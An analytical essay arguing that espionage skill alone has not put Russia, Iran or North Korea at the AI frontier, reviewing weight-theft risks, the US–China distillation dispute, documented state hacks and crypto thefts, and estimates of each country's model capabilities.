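# Why Russia, Iran and North Korea lag in frontier AI despite strong espionage services

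## The argument and the terms it uses

Russia, Iran and North Korea all run intelligence services with long records of hacking foreign networks and taking foreign technology, but none of the three has built a frontier model. RAND, an American research organisation, defines a frontier model as an AI model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development. This standard rises as models improve, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago would be far behind it now, and a state that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep building new models.

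American laboratories lead in December 2026, and Chinese ones are some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among publicly available models on 3 December. Open-weight models are those whose developers have published the weights for anyone to download. The best of these was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and an Anthropic model had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

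The three states' absence from frontier AI is puzzling because AI secrets look easy to steal. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, estimated that the file containing a leading model runs to several terabytes, about the capacity of one large hard drive, and noted that a valuable training technique may fit in a single sentence. The file is the model itself, so a thief has nothing left to build, unlike someone who steals the plans for a jet engine.

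### The argument in steps

1. Russia, Iran and North Korea are good at stealing secrets, technical ones included.
2. None of them has a frontier model.
3. If skill at stealing were enough to produce a frontier model, at least one of them would probably have one by now.
4. So skill at stealing is not enough, and something else limits them.

The usual explanation for the lag is that espionage is not enough without an AI ecosystem, meaning the chips, data centres, researchers, companies, investors and customers that together let a country build AI models. Economists would add absorptive capacity, the ability to use outside knowledge.

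The argument depends mostly on step 3, which assumes that the three services seriously tried to steal from AI laboratories. A service that never tried would also have no stolen model, so the lack of one doesn't show that it tried and failed. The three states also have much in common, especially sanctions, so they provide weaker evidence than three independent cases would.

Writers on AI security have made parts of this argument about Russia. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, judges that Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, writes that sanctions have kept Russia from developing frontier models on its own, and that its military developers adapt Chinese open-weight models instead. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*,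 a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), gives the general principle that a stolen training recipe has value only for someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out.

### How laboratories make a frontier model, and what a thief could take

A current AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections that each have a numerical strength. An algorithm, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers during training by adjusting them whenever the model gets something wrong, across an enormous number of examples. The resulting numbers are the model weights. They are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The stages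 of development below overlap, and developers repeat them.

Developers start by collecting data, such as text, code and images, from the internet and elsewhere. They remove duplicates and junk, and pay people to write worked examples. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In April 2026 hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American laboratories, and Toner thinks much of it could help to train advanced models. But whoever holds the data still has to pay for every later stage of development.

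Those stages run on compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models. Because chips differ in power, analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents. One unit equals the power of a single H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Stanford HAI put the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs data that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries combined.

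Chip designs can be stolen. In January 2026 an American court convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, of taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its own AI chips. Toner points out that such designs are of limited use without access to a leading-edge factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC operates the vast majority of those. Finished chips can also be smuggled. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute. Unlike a stolen file, which a spy can copy once and run on every machine he owns, each smuggled chip has to be physically moved.

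Before committing to a large training run, researchers test ideas in smaller ones to learn which still work as models grow. Outsiders tend to underrate this stage. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), experiments take up most of what AI laboratories spend on compute, far more than the final run that produces the model people use. The experiments yield algorithmic insights, which are techniques and design know-how that make models better, or cheaper to build or run. They cover network architecture, data cleaning, training methods, and ways to run a finished model faster. Their cumulative effect is large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

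Insights are also the hardest thing to guard, because they are in code, chat messages and people's heads. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Researchers also legally take insights with them when they change jobs. A stolen insight lets a developer skip some experiments, but perhaps fewer than one would expect. Epoch AI found that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, although they can read the published literature and study their rivals' products.

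The next step is the final training run, which specialists call pre-training. Bengio and colleagues say it uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is largely unrefined.

Post-training then turns the base model into something useful. Developers show it examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and a scoring system rewards the good ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often do the scoring. The finished weights are especially valuable because whoever steals them gets the model's abilities without having to hire the team, do months of research or pay for the training, and can modify the model freely. The thief still needs chips for inference, which means running a trained model to get answers, and serving a whole economy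 takes far more chips than serving a few users.

Post-training is also the stage where distillation helps most. Distillation means training one model (the "student") on the outputs of a stronger one (the "teacher"). Developers often do this with their own models. Google, for instance, trained its small, cheap Gemini Flash models on the outputs of its larger ones. A competitor can also buy access to a rival's model, send it millions of questions and train on the replies. This doesn't require breaking in, but it doesn't give the competitor the model's weights either. According to Toner, distillation can speed up or replace some phases of making another model, but it cannot copy a model wholesale.

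Anyone in Moscow, Tehran or Pyongyang can download an open-weight model that, on Raschka's figures, trails the best public model by about three months. A state that stole the weights of the leading public model would therefore gain roughly three months. It would gain more by stealing models that laboratories have not released.

### The dispute over China

The argument matters mostly because of China, which does build models close to the frontier and which American officials accuse of getting there by theft. The fullest official statement of this accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI. It names six Chinese companies and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy for developing AI. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details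 Distillation for Military Use*, also calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models.

Beijing rejects the US claims of "malicious" distillation, and a foreign ministry spokesperson instead credited "high-level technological self-reliance" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The two sides also dispute the word "theft". Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) presents distillation as a widely accepted industry technique that Americans have relabelled as stealing. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the White House accepts small-scale or authorised distillation as normal but objects to industrial-scale distillation that relies on fraudulent accounts, evasion or breaches of terms of service.

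Many American analysts also doubt that distillation explains China's position. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that Kimi owed much of its success to talent, infrastructure and resources. A commentator in Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* thought the narrow gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models made it much harder to believe that Chinese laboratories keep up through distillation alone.

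For anyone on the doubters' side, Russia, Iran and North Korea are tempting evidence. If stealing were the secret of China's success, the reasoning goes, three other accomplished thieves ought to have succeeded too. Whether that works depends on which of three claims the speaker has in mind:

- Theft is not sufficient to produce a frontier model.
- Theft does not help.
- Theft did not help China.

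The step-by-step argument supports only the claim that theft alone is not sufficient to put a state at the frontier. This is useful against anyone who thinks a stolen file or recipe would be enough, but the security agencies do not think so. A company can make distillation the core of its strategy only if it already has engineers, chips and a model to train.

The claim that theft does not help is much stronger, and it does not follow from these states' failure. Suppose the leading laboratory has 100 units of compute, a Chinese competitor has 10, and a sanctioned state has 0.1. If stolen know-how makes each unit three times as productive, the competitor performs as if it had 30 units and the sanctioned state as if it had 0.3. Theft helped both by the same factor, but only the competitor's gain is large enough to notice. If theft works as a multiplier, a state with very little compute will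 look much the same whether it steals brilliantly or not at all, so we cannot infer from its failure how large the multiplier is.

The starting gap in that example is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Its rough guess is that distillation narrows such a gap several-fold without closing it, but it calls the evidence patchy.

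Only evidence about China can settle whether theft helped it, and some exists. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, collects Anthropic's allegations that four Chinese firms used roughly 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. These are Anthropic's own counts, and they measure the firms' effort rather than how much they benefited. SCSP cautions that benchmark scores cannot separate home-grown progress from gains due to distillation.

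In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who has built open models, went through an earlier batch of these allegations firm by firm. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter, but that the traffic from Moonshot AI and MiniMax, perhaps 150 to 400 billion tokens in all, could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He still would not call distillation a crucial factor, partly because reinforcement learning at scale requires a model to learn from its own attempts, which another model's output can't replace. Beren (2026) makes the same technical point in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. He is one of the firmest sceptics in the debate, but even he grants that training on a frontier model's outputs gives a student model a fast, cheap start.

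Researchers and officials disagree about how much distillation helped Chinese developers, but hardly anyone outside Beijing's official line claims it did not help at all. Toner seems about right that it gave them some boost, that public information does not show how much, and that it is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up.

Russia, Iran and North Korea are of interest because their spies and hackers are skilled, whereas most of the recent evidence about China concerns companies that bought subscriptions in bulk and routed questions through proxies. Doing this takes persistence and some money, but not an intelligence service. A Russian or Iranian developer could try the same thing now, but would then need a capable model of its own to train on the answers, and the chips to train it with.

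## What the three states' intelligence services have stolen

There is plenty of public evidence that Russia, Iran and North Korea are good at stealing secrets, but it covers only detected thefts, and most of it comes from victims, American prosecutors, or security firms that sell protection against the same hackers. The three states also want different things. The best-known Russian operations collected political and security intelligence, Iranian hackers took terabytes of research papers, and North Korea's most skilled hackers mostly steal money.

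### Russia

Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, is responsible for one of the widest espionage operations ever made public. The operation came to light in December 2020 and is named after SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software many large organisations use to manage their networks. Its targets were SolarWinds' customers. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies among the victims, and in April it formally blamed the SVR. The hackers read email at the Treasury and the Justice Department, among other places. Microsoft, also a victim, said the intruders had looked at some of its source code and downloaded a small part of it.

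Three years later the SVR was inside Microsoft again. In January, Microsoft (2024) disclosed that hackers had taken emails and attached documents from a very small percentage of its corporate accounts, starting in late November 2023. The accounts belonged to senior leaders and to staff in cybersecurity, legal and other departments. Microsoft blamed Midnight Blizzard, the Russian state group behind the SolarWinds hack, which it used to call Nobelium. The group seems to have started by looking for what Microsoft knew about it, which is counter-intelligence rather than technology theft. Microsoft said at that point that it had no evidence that the hackers had accessed customers' systems, source code or AI systems.

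In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the hackers had used information from the emails to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems, and that they were trying to exploit passwords and other secrets customers had shared with the company by email. Fortune (2024), which identified them as SVR hackers, wrote that Microsoft was still trying to evict them. Microsoft's March statement does not specify which code they reached. It also does not mention AI systems, so it neither repeats nor withdraws what the company said about those systems in January.

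That omission matters because Microsoft has run OpenAI's models in its own data centres for years. An SVR team with access to Microsoft's internal systems was probably closer to frontier AI than any other Russian operation on the public record, whether or not it was looking for AI. Nothing published shows that the team took any AI technology.

The SVR does target technology when it has a reason to. In July 2020 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the same hackers had targeted developers of COVID-19 vaccines in Britain, the United States and Canada, probably to steal their research. Soviet services pursued foreign technology on a much larger scale during the Cold War. But the SVR's two most famous recent operations are better evidence that it can break into well-defended networks than that it wants industrial secrets.

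### Iran

The biggest documented Iranian theft was of academic work. In March 2018 American prosecutors charged nine men connected with the Mabna Institute, a company in Tehran. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nine Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*, the institute's founders set it up in about 2013 to help Iranian universities and research organisations steal access to foreign scientific resources. Prosecutors say the institute stole from universities for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces that also gathers intelligence.

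According to the indictment, from 2013 until at least December 2017 Mabna's hackers targeted more than 100,000 professors' accounts and got into about 8,000 of them, at 144 American universities and 176 in other countries. They took about 31.5 terabytes of data.

In August 2026 prosecutors widened the case to 17 defendants. The U.S. Department of Justice's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026) raises the number of foreign universities to 178 and lists at least 42 American companies, 11 foreign ones and five federal and state agencies whose staff had email stolen. Several of the new defendants allegedly took part in breaking into the television company HBO. Prosecutors accuse one man, already charged separately over that attack, of trying to extort about $6 million in Bitcoin from the company. The targets also included technology firms and defence contractors,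 though Defense One's *DOJ charges 17 Iranians in cybertheft campaign* (2026) notes that prosecutors did not name them. These are all still accusations, and in 2018 prosecutors described the original nine defendants as fugitives.

Mabna's hackers stole several times as much data as the weights of a leading AI model would take up, which Toner put at several terabytes. I think this is weak evidence that Iran could steal the weights from an AI laboratory. The hackers gathered their data over more than four years from some 320 universities, many of them probably not hard to break into, whereas stealing weights would mean taking one very large file out of one closely watched network.

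A student at any of the victim universities could also have read much of the stolen material in the library. The hackers took journals, theses, dissertations and electronic books in every field from engineering to the social sciences. The Iranian website Megapaper then sold the documents to customers including Iranian public universities, while a second Iranian site, Gigapaper, sold access to foreign library systems through professors' stolen accounts. The often-quoted figure of $3.4 billion is what American universities had paid to obtain and access this material, and Defense One points out that prosecutors did not present the whole sum as a loss.

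Mabna in effect ran a pirate library, and the military was a client. It supplied foreign journals that Iranian researchers had trouble getting legally. But it would have done little for Iranian AI, because most machine-learning researchers already put their papers online for free, and the know-how that laboratories keep to themselves isn't in university libraries.

Other American cases also mix state work with private business. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges Four Iranian Nationals for Multi-Year Cyber Campaign* describes a campaign against American companies, and one of the four accused also worked for an IRGC electronic warfare and cyber defence unit. The department's *Two Iranian Nationals Charged in Cyber Theft Campaign* describes a pair who allegedly broke into computers in the United States, Europe and the Middle East, only sometimes at the Iranian government's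 request.

Since American and Israeli strikes on Iran began in February 2026, the cyberattacks in the news have differed from the earlier thefts of research. Defense One lists a disruptive attack on the medical technology company Stryker, the compromise of the FBI director's personal email, and attacks on industrial control systems. Investigators have linked all of them to suspected Iran-aligned groups. Iran may well have more urgent uses for its hackers during the war than collecting research.

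### North Korea

North Korea is the only one of the three that steals technology, wages and cash, all on a large scale.

North Korea's technology theft serves the armed forces first. In July 2024 American, British and South Korean agencies accused a unit of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's military intelligence service, of stealing technical information from defence, aerospace, nuclear and engineering organisations around the world. The unit sought data on tanks, submarines, fighter aircraft, missiles, satellites and uranium enrichment. According to an American indictment published the same day, the hackers took more than 30 gigabytes of data from one American defence contractor, including unclassified information about materials for military aircraft and satellites.

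North Korea also spies on friendly countries. SentinelOne, an American security firm, reported in 2023 that North Korean hackers had broken into NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a Russian missile maker. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *North Korea steps up on several fronts* describes North Korean diplomats gathering intelligence in Moscow and Beijing as well as in Europe. Some embassies have "science and technology attachés", whose tasks include collecting scientific articles in bulk and buying products through procurement networks. Much of this is legal, and a good deal of it is routine.

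North Korea has several thousand computer specialists working around the world, many of whom hide their nationality behind false identities or front companies in China and Russia. They take ordinary programming jobs with foreign firms, mainly to earn money for the state. The Estonian service says that a specialist can earn hundreds of thousands of euros a year and must hand over nearly 90% of it, which brings the state hundreds of millions of euros annually. The jobs also give the specialists access to their employers' systems. In one case the Estonian service describes, a North Korean downloaded confidential business information from a Western firm and, when the firm tried to dismiss him, threatened to publish it unless the firm paid.

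Cryptocurrency theft brings in far more. Asia Times reported an estimate by the blockchain research firm Chainalysis that North Korea stole at least $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, a record at the time. That was about 59% of all cryptocurrency stolen worldwide that year (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*). Most of North Korea's haul came from a single exchange, Bybit.

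On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.4 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, breaking a record set less than a year earlier. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) calls it the largest hack in the history of cryptocurrency and attributes it to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group that has robbed the industry repeatedly. A second tracing firm, TRM Labs, reached the same conclusion independently enough to add some support. Reuters' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance crypto* (2026) quotes TRM as saying it used evidence from outside the blockchain as well as on it.

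Issuers of certain digital currencies and the council that oversees one blockchain froze nearly $2.7 billion of the stolen funds, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. The attackers still hold $2.4 billion in currencies that no issuer can freeze. Lee (2026), in *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*, equates the original theft to 22% of North Korea's GDP in 2025. On the same basis, the $2.4 billion would be about 8%.

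Estimates of how much cryptocurrency North Korea has stolen differ. TRM Labs counts $12.8 billion from 100 incidents since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026. Chainalysis counts $13.24 billion over a shorter period, from 2021 to 29 October 2026, according to the Korean news report *전 세계 코인 해킹 피해 89%가 북한 연관…5년간 18조원 탈취 추정* (이, 2026). The two firms presumably disagree about which thefts to blame on North Korea. Five hacks account for $9.1 billion of TRM Labs' total.

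These thefts are the best evidence on record of the attackers' skill. An exchange that can lose more than a billion dollars in 20 minutes has at least as much reason to protect its keys as an AI laboratory has to protect its weights, and TraderTraitor has stolen from several exchanges. The thefts also make it harder to explain North Korea's absence from frontier AI by poverty alone. The attackers still hold cryptocurrency from Bybit worth several times what Bengio and colleagues say a leading AI system costs to develop, although a sanctioned state cannot easily spend it on what such a system needs.

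### How much of it was AI technology

As far as anyone has shown, the intelligence services of Russia, Iran and North Korea have stolen very little frontier AI technology. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025, and no government or laboratory appears to have announced one in the year since.

The better-known thefts from AI developers have not been attributed to these three states. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI's executives believed the person who broke into the company's internal messages was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Linwei Ding took Google's chip files to benefit China, and in their advisory on distillation, the American agencies accuse only Chinese companies.

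Russia has a clearer record of stealing chip technology. In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison for passing chip-making information to Russia. He had worked for ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the world's most advanced chips, and for the chipmaker NXP. AI depends on chips, but knowing something about how factories make them is many steps away from having an AI chip, and further still from having a model.

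The Estonian service lists 16 kinds of information and equipment that North Korea wants, including "artificial intelligence and data technologies". Others include paint for submarines, seeds, fertiliser plants and electric tractors from China. The list does not rank its items, so it doesn't show how much effort goes into AI. It suggests that the government is trying to fill many gaps across the whole economy, including AI.

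Reports of these states' hackers "using AI" are far more common than reports of AI theft, and people easily confuse the two. A hacker who asks a chatbot to fix some code has stolen nothing from the company that built the chatbot. An essay by KCSI, a British centre for the study of intelligence, does not keep them separate. It argues that Russia's weakness in AI has made technology theft "essential", and that AI models are easy to steal because a thief can download them. But its examples are all of Russian operatives using models that were already available to them. Hackers from Russian military intelligence used malware that sent requests to Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Others opened accounts with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which OpenAI and Google later suspended. These examples are good evidence that Russian services depend on foreign AI, but not that they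 have stolen any.

Iran's hackers behave similarly. Google reported in January 2025 that they used Gemini more heavily than any other country's state hackers did.

North Korean hackers have also begun to run AI models on their own machines. In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians reported that Kimsuky, a state espionage group, had installed several ready-made programs for running AI models on a server it controlled. An operator had apparently asked one to search a collection of documents for passwords and cryptocurrency credentials. Genians looked for signs that the group was training or adapting its own models and found none. The pseudonymous analyst cyberwarrior76, in *The Offline Turn*, judges the evidence credible but stresses that it comes from a single firm. Running models locally hides the hackers' activity from American AI companies, which have banned many North Korean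 accounts.

North Korea has also set up an AI research unit for its hackers. According to the security firm DTEX, Research Center 227 opened in Pyongyang in March 2025 with about ninety specialists. It reportedly works to improve hacking, for instance by producing false identities and deceptive documents, but nobody has publicly tied any particular attack to it. EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026) reports that researchers suspect AI is already helping TraderTraitor choose whom to steal from.

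North Korea's IT workers are the AI users who could most easily turn to stealing the technology. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Koreans had used its models to pass technical interviews at large American companies and then to do the work, although some of them could not write basic code unaided. A worker who can get hired at one technology company might also get hired at an AI laboratory or one of its suppliers, and gain inside access without hacking. No public case shows that this has happened.

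This lack of public reports is uncertain evidence of whether the three states ever tried and failed, because victims often learn of a theft late. The SVR had been in Microsoft's email for about seven weeks before the company noticed, and Mabna had been operating for some five years before prosecutors charged anyone. A theft of AI secrets in 2026 might therefore not become public until 2027 or well after, and a laboratory that discovered one might prefer to keep quiet. Cryptocurrency thefts are easier to detect because the transfers appear on a public blockchain, which is partly why North Korea's record looks fuller than the other two states'.

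Still, in the cases investigators have seen, Russian and North Korean hackers who wanted a model either used one that its developer was giving away or signed up for an account.

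## How far behind the three states are in AI

Russia builds its own large language models and trails the American frontier by roughly a year, perhaps more. Iran unveiled a prototype of a national AI platform in 2025, less than a year before the war. North Korean researchers have made progress with narrower systems such as facial recognition, but there is no public sign that they have trained a large general-purpose model.

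### Russia's models

Sber, a state-controlled company and Russia's largest bank, presented its newest model, GigaChat 4, in Moscow on 26 November 2026. Anyone may download its weights (also called parameters) and use them commercially. Antipov (2026), in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*, gives its size as 708 billion parameters. The model has many specialised parts and uses only a few of them, with about 41 billion parameters in total, for each token. Sber planned to train it on about 20 trillion tokens, up from 11 trillion for the previous generation.

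That is a serious modern model, and fairly cheap. The business daily Ведомости, in *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026), cites experts who estimate that it cost 4 to 6 billion roubles to develop, or roughly $50 million to $70 million. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars.

GigaChat 4's scores, which come from Sber's own technical report, are uneven. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real bugs in software projects, it scored 80.9%, up from 64.7% for its predecessor, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models carry out jobs through a computer's command line, it scored 71.3%, above China's DeepSeek 4.1 (61.8%) but below France's Mistral Large 4 (77.8%).

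GigaChat 4 did much worse on two other tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, it scored 23.9% against DeepSeek's 43.4%. On DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, it scored 35.4% against 74.3% for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, according to Faisal (2026) in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*.

One way to estimate the lag from such scores is to find when an American model first reached them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified in November 2025, so GigaChat 4 is a year behind on that test. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam in August 2025, without tools such as web search. If Sber also tested without tools, GigaChat 4 is at least 15 months behind on that exam. The second figure is probably the better guide, because the bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects and their fixes may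 be in a model's training data. Developers everywhere have also spent years tuning their models for that kind of task.

Sber has stayed roughly the same distance behind the frontier for two years. In November 2024 it presented GigaChat MAX, which scored 80% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge. American models had reached that score more than a year earlier (Dubow 2025, *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language*). Sber had to improve a lot to keep the gap steady, because the leaders were improving quickly too.

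Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, is the other main developer. In September 2026 it published Alice AI Foundation LLM, which has 80 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time, according to Монахова's *Яндекс открыл доступ к новой ИИ-модели Alice AI Foundation LLM*. Yandex trained it from scratch, whereas some leading Russian models are adaptations of Chinese ones. According to the headline of Darth Sahara's report (2026), *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля*, it beats DeepSeek and Nvidia's Nemotron at programming and olympiad mathematics with half as many active parameters.

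That would be a good result for efficiency, but it is weak evidence of the distance to the frontier. The published model is only a base model, without post-training. Yandex is using it to test design ideas for a future reasoning model, according to Открытые системы's *Яндекс разместил в открытом доступе свою новую ИИ-модель* (2026).

Ordinary Russians mostly use Yandex's AI assistant, Alice. It had a 67% share in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 29% for DeepSeek and 7% for ChatGPT, according to data from the mobile operator Beeline reported in www1.ru's *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (2026). (The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some people use several assistants.) These shares are a poor measure of quality, because Russian bank cards no longer work for ChatGPT subscriptions and Yandex can promote Alice to the millions who already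 use its search engine and browser.

Business customers have more choice, and they behave differently. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that Yandex's models processed only 54% of the tokens on Yandex's own platform for companies in the first half of 2026, while Alibaba's Qwen processed 21.2% and DeepSeek 13.5%. Price is part of the reason.

### Estimates of the Russian gap

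People who have tried to sum up Russia's position in one figure have come up with very different answers:

- German Gref, who runs Sber, said on 24 September 2026 that Russian models trail Chinese ones by about six months, and that Chinese models trail American ones by about the same. This is from Компьютерра's *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем* (2026).
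- Dmitry Solntsev, who heads the bank's Siberian division, put GigaChat about one month behind the latest DeepSeek, down from a year when development began. The news site Век reported this in *GigaChat отстаёт от DeepSeek всего на месяц заявил президент Сибирского банка Сбербанка* (2026).
- Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive now in London, told the Wall Street Journal in late 2025 that Russia was "years behind". The Greek newspaper To Vima republished the article.
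- The same article gave two rankings. The best Russian model was 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, where users rate models, and Russia was 28th of 36 countries in Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool.

The figures disagree partly because they measure different things. Stanford's tool rates a country's whole AI ecosystem, including research and investment, so a country with one good model and little else can rank 28th. LM Arena compares models by showing users two anonymous answers to their question and having them vote for the better one. But it ranks each version of a model separately, so one company can fill five or six places with the same product, and 25th place may reflect a small or a large gap in quality. The result is still disappointing, because a Russian developer should have an advantage in Russian, and the models ranked above its own included old versions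 of ChatGPT and Gemini.

Both rankings are also a year old and predate GigaChat 4. Sber now claims that GigaChat 4 leads in Russian conversation, with 86 points to Qwen 3.5's 82.

Estimates in months have a different weakness, because they depend on which test and which rival are used. GigaChat 4 is ahead of DeepSeek 4.1 on Terminal-Bench and far behind it on Humanity's Last Exam. Gref's estimate that China is six months behind the United States is also open to question. On Raschka's figures, that lag is about three months, which would put Russia nine months behind the United States instead of twelve, though those figures leave out unreleased American models.

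Solntsev's estimate of a one-month lag is hard to believe. He runs a regional bank and doesn't build AI models. Four weeks after Век reported his estimate, Sber released a model that, by Sber's own figures, scored about half as high as DeepSeek's on the two harder tests.

Gref deserves more trust, because the head of a company rarely gains by admitting that its product is behind. Alexander Krainov, who directs AI development at Yandex, said something similar a few days later, according to BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026). But Gref also said that Russian developers are as good as Chinese ones in everything except computing power, a claim that serves his company's interests because it is trying to buy chips. Six months is best read as Russia's minimum lag behind China.

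A developer can mislead with real test scores by choosing which tests and rival models to include. Sber's comparison left out the strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8, as Faisal points out. The press release that ITWeb published as *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026) is more selective still. It names the rival where GigaChat 4 came first or tied for first, but for programming it gives only GigaChat 4's own score, and for work as an agent only the improvement on Sber's previous model.

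Sber is less likely to have made up its scores. It has published the weights, so anyone with sixteen H100s can rerun the tests, and a made-up score would probably be discovered. No outside evaluator had rerun them by 28 November, two days after the launch. The company also publishes unflattering results. Its model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, gives that model's base version 85.3% on MMLU, behind the 88.7% of a DeepSeek model two-thirds its size.

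In March 2026, professors at Skoltech, a technical university in Moscow, gave an earlier version of GigaChat an outside test of 500 computer science questions. It answered 76.9% correctly and earned a "good", the second-highest Russian grade, according to Skoltech's *GigaChat passed a knowledge test in mathematics and computer science* (2026). The questions were new, so the model could not have memorised the answers. But GigaChat's score alone doesn't show how far it is behind other models.

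### Iran

Iran's main public effort is a national AI platform, which Sharif University of Technology developed with the government's science and technology office. Iran unveiled a prototype on 15 March 2025, according to Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025). The nearly 100 researchers and experts who had worked on the project described a system with language models, models that handle more than text, software agents, and applications for various industries. The final version was due in March 2026, after a year of trials with a growing number of users.

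At the unveiling, officials talked mostly about independence. Vice-President Hossein Afshin said sanctions would come too late because Iran already had the technology. Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads a research institute, said the platform would keep working if Iran lost its internet connection and did not rely on any foreign company's service. Both would also be true of a foreign open-weight model downloaded and installed in Tehran, so they don't show that Iranians trained the models themselves.

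Hossein Asadi, who represented Sharif in the project, said Iran compared poorly with other countries in the region on AI indicators. He mentioned a falling number of research articles and slow growth in the number of AI companies.

The American and Israeli strikes began a month before the planned release. In June Iran announced that it was rebuilding the platform after war damage.

Estimating Iran's lag in months requires test scores, but the officials at the unveiling described features and gave no scores. Dorna, a Persian-language model that the Iranian company Part released in 2024 by adapting Meta's Llama 3, gives a rough idea of scale. It has 8 billion parameters, about a ninetieth as many as GigaChat 4. Iran may have a better model by now, but nothing on record shows that it is close to Russia.

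### North Korea

South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy, a think tank affiliated with the country's intelligence service, has studied what North Korean universities publish about AI. According to a summary by the Human Rights Foundation, the institute concluded that North Korea has probably developed working systems for facial recognition, speech synthesis, voice analysis and visual object tracking. Most of the hardware dated from 2016 to 2018 or consisted of second-hand chips smuggled into the country.

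HRF calls these advances rapid and alarming, and they are for anyone living under North Korean surveillance. But all four systems are built for a single job each, and they need a tiny fraction of the compute that a large language model does. In 2014, Facebook's researchers came close to human accuracy at matching faces. A country can become quite good at such tasks with ten-year-old chips and still be far from able to train a model like GigaChat.

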